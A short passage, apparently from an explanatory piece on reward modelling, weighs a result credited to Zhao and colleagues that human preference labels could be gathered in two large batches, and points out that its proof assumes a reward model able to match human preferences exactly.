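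Zhao and colleagues suggest that one intermediate policy may be enough, so a team could collect its labels in two large batches without updating the models while people are labelling. This would suit human annotators much better than 313 small rounds. But the proof assumes that some setting of the reward model's parameters matches human preferences exactly, so enough well-spread labels would remove every error. A real reward model may have errors that no setting can remove, and the theorem doesn't establish how many rounds of fresh labels those would require.
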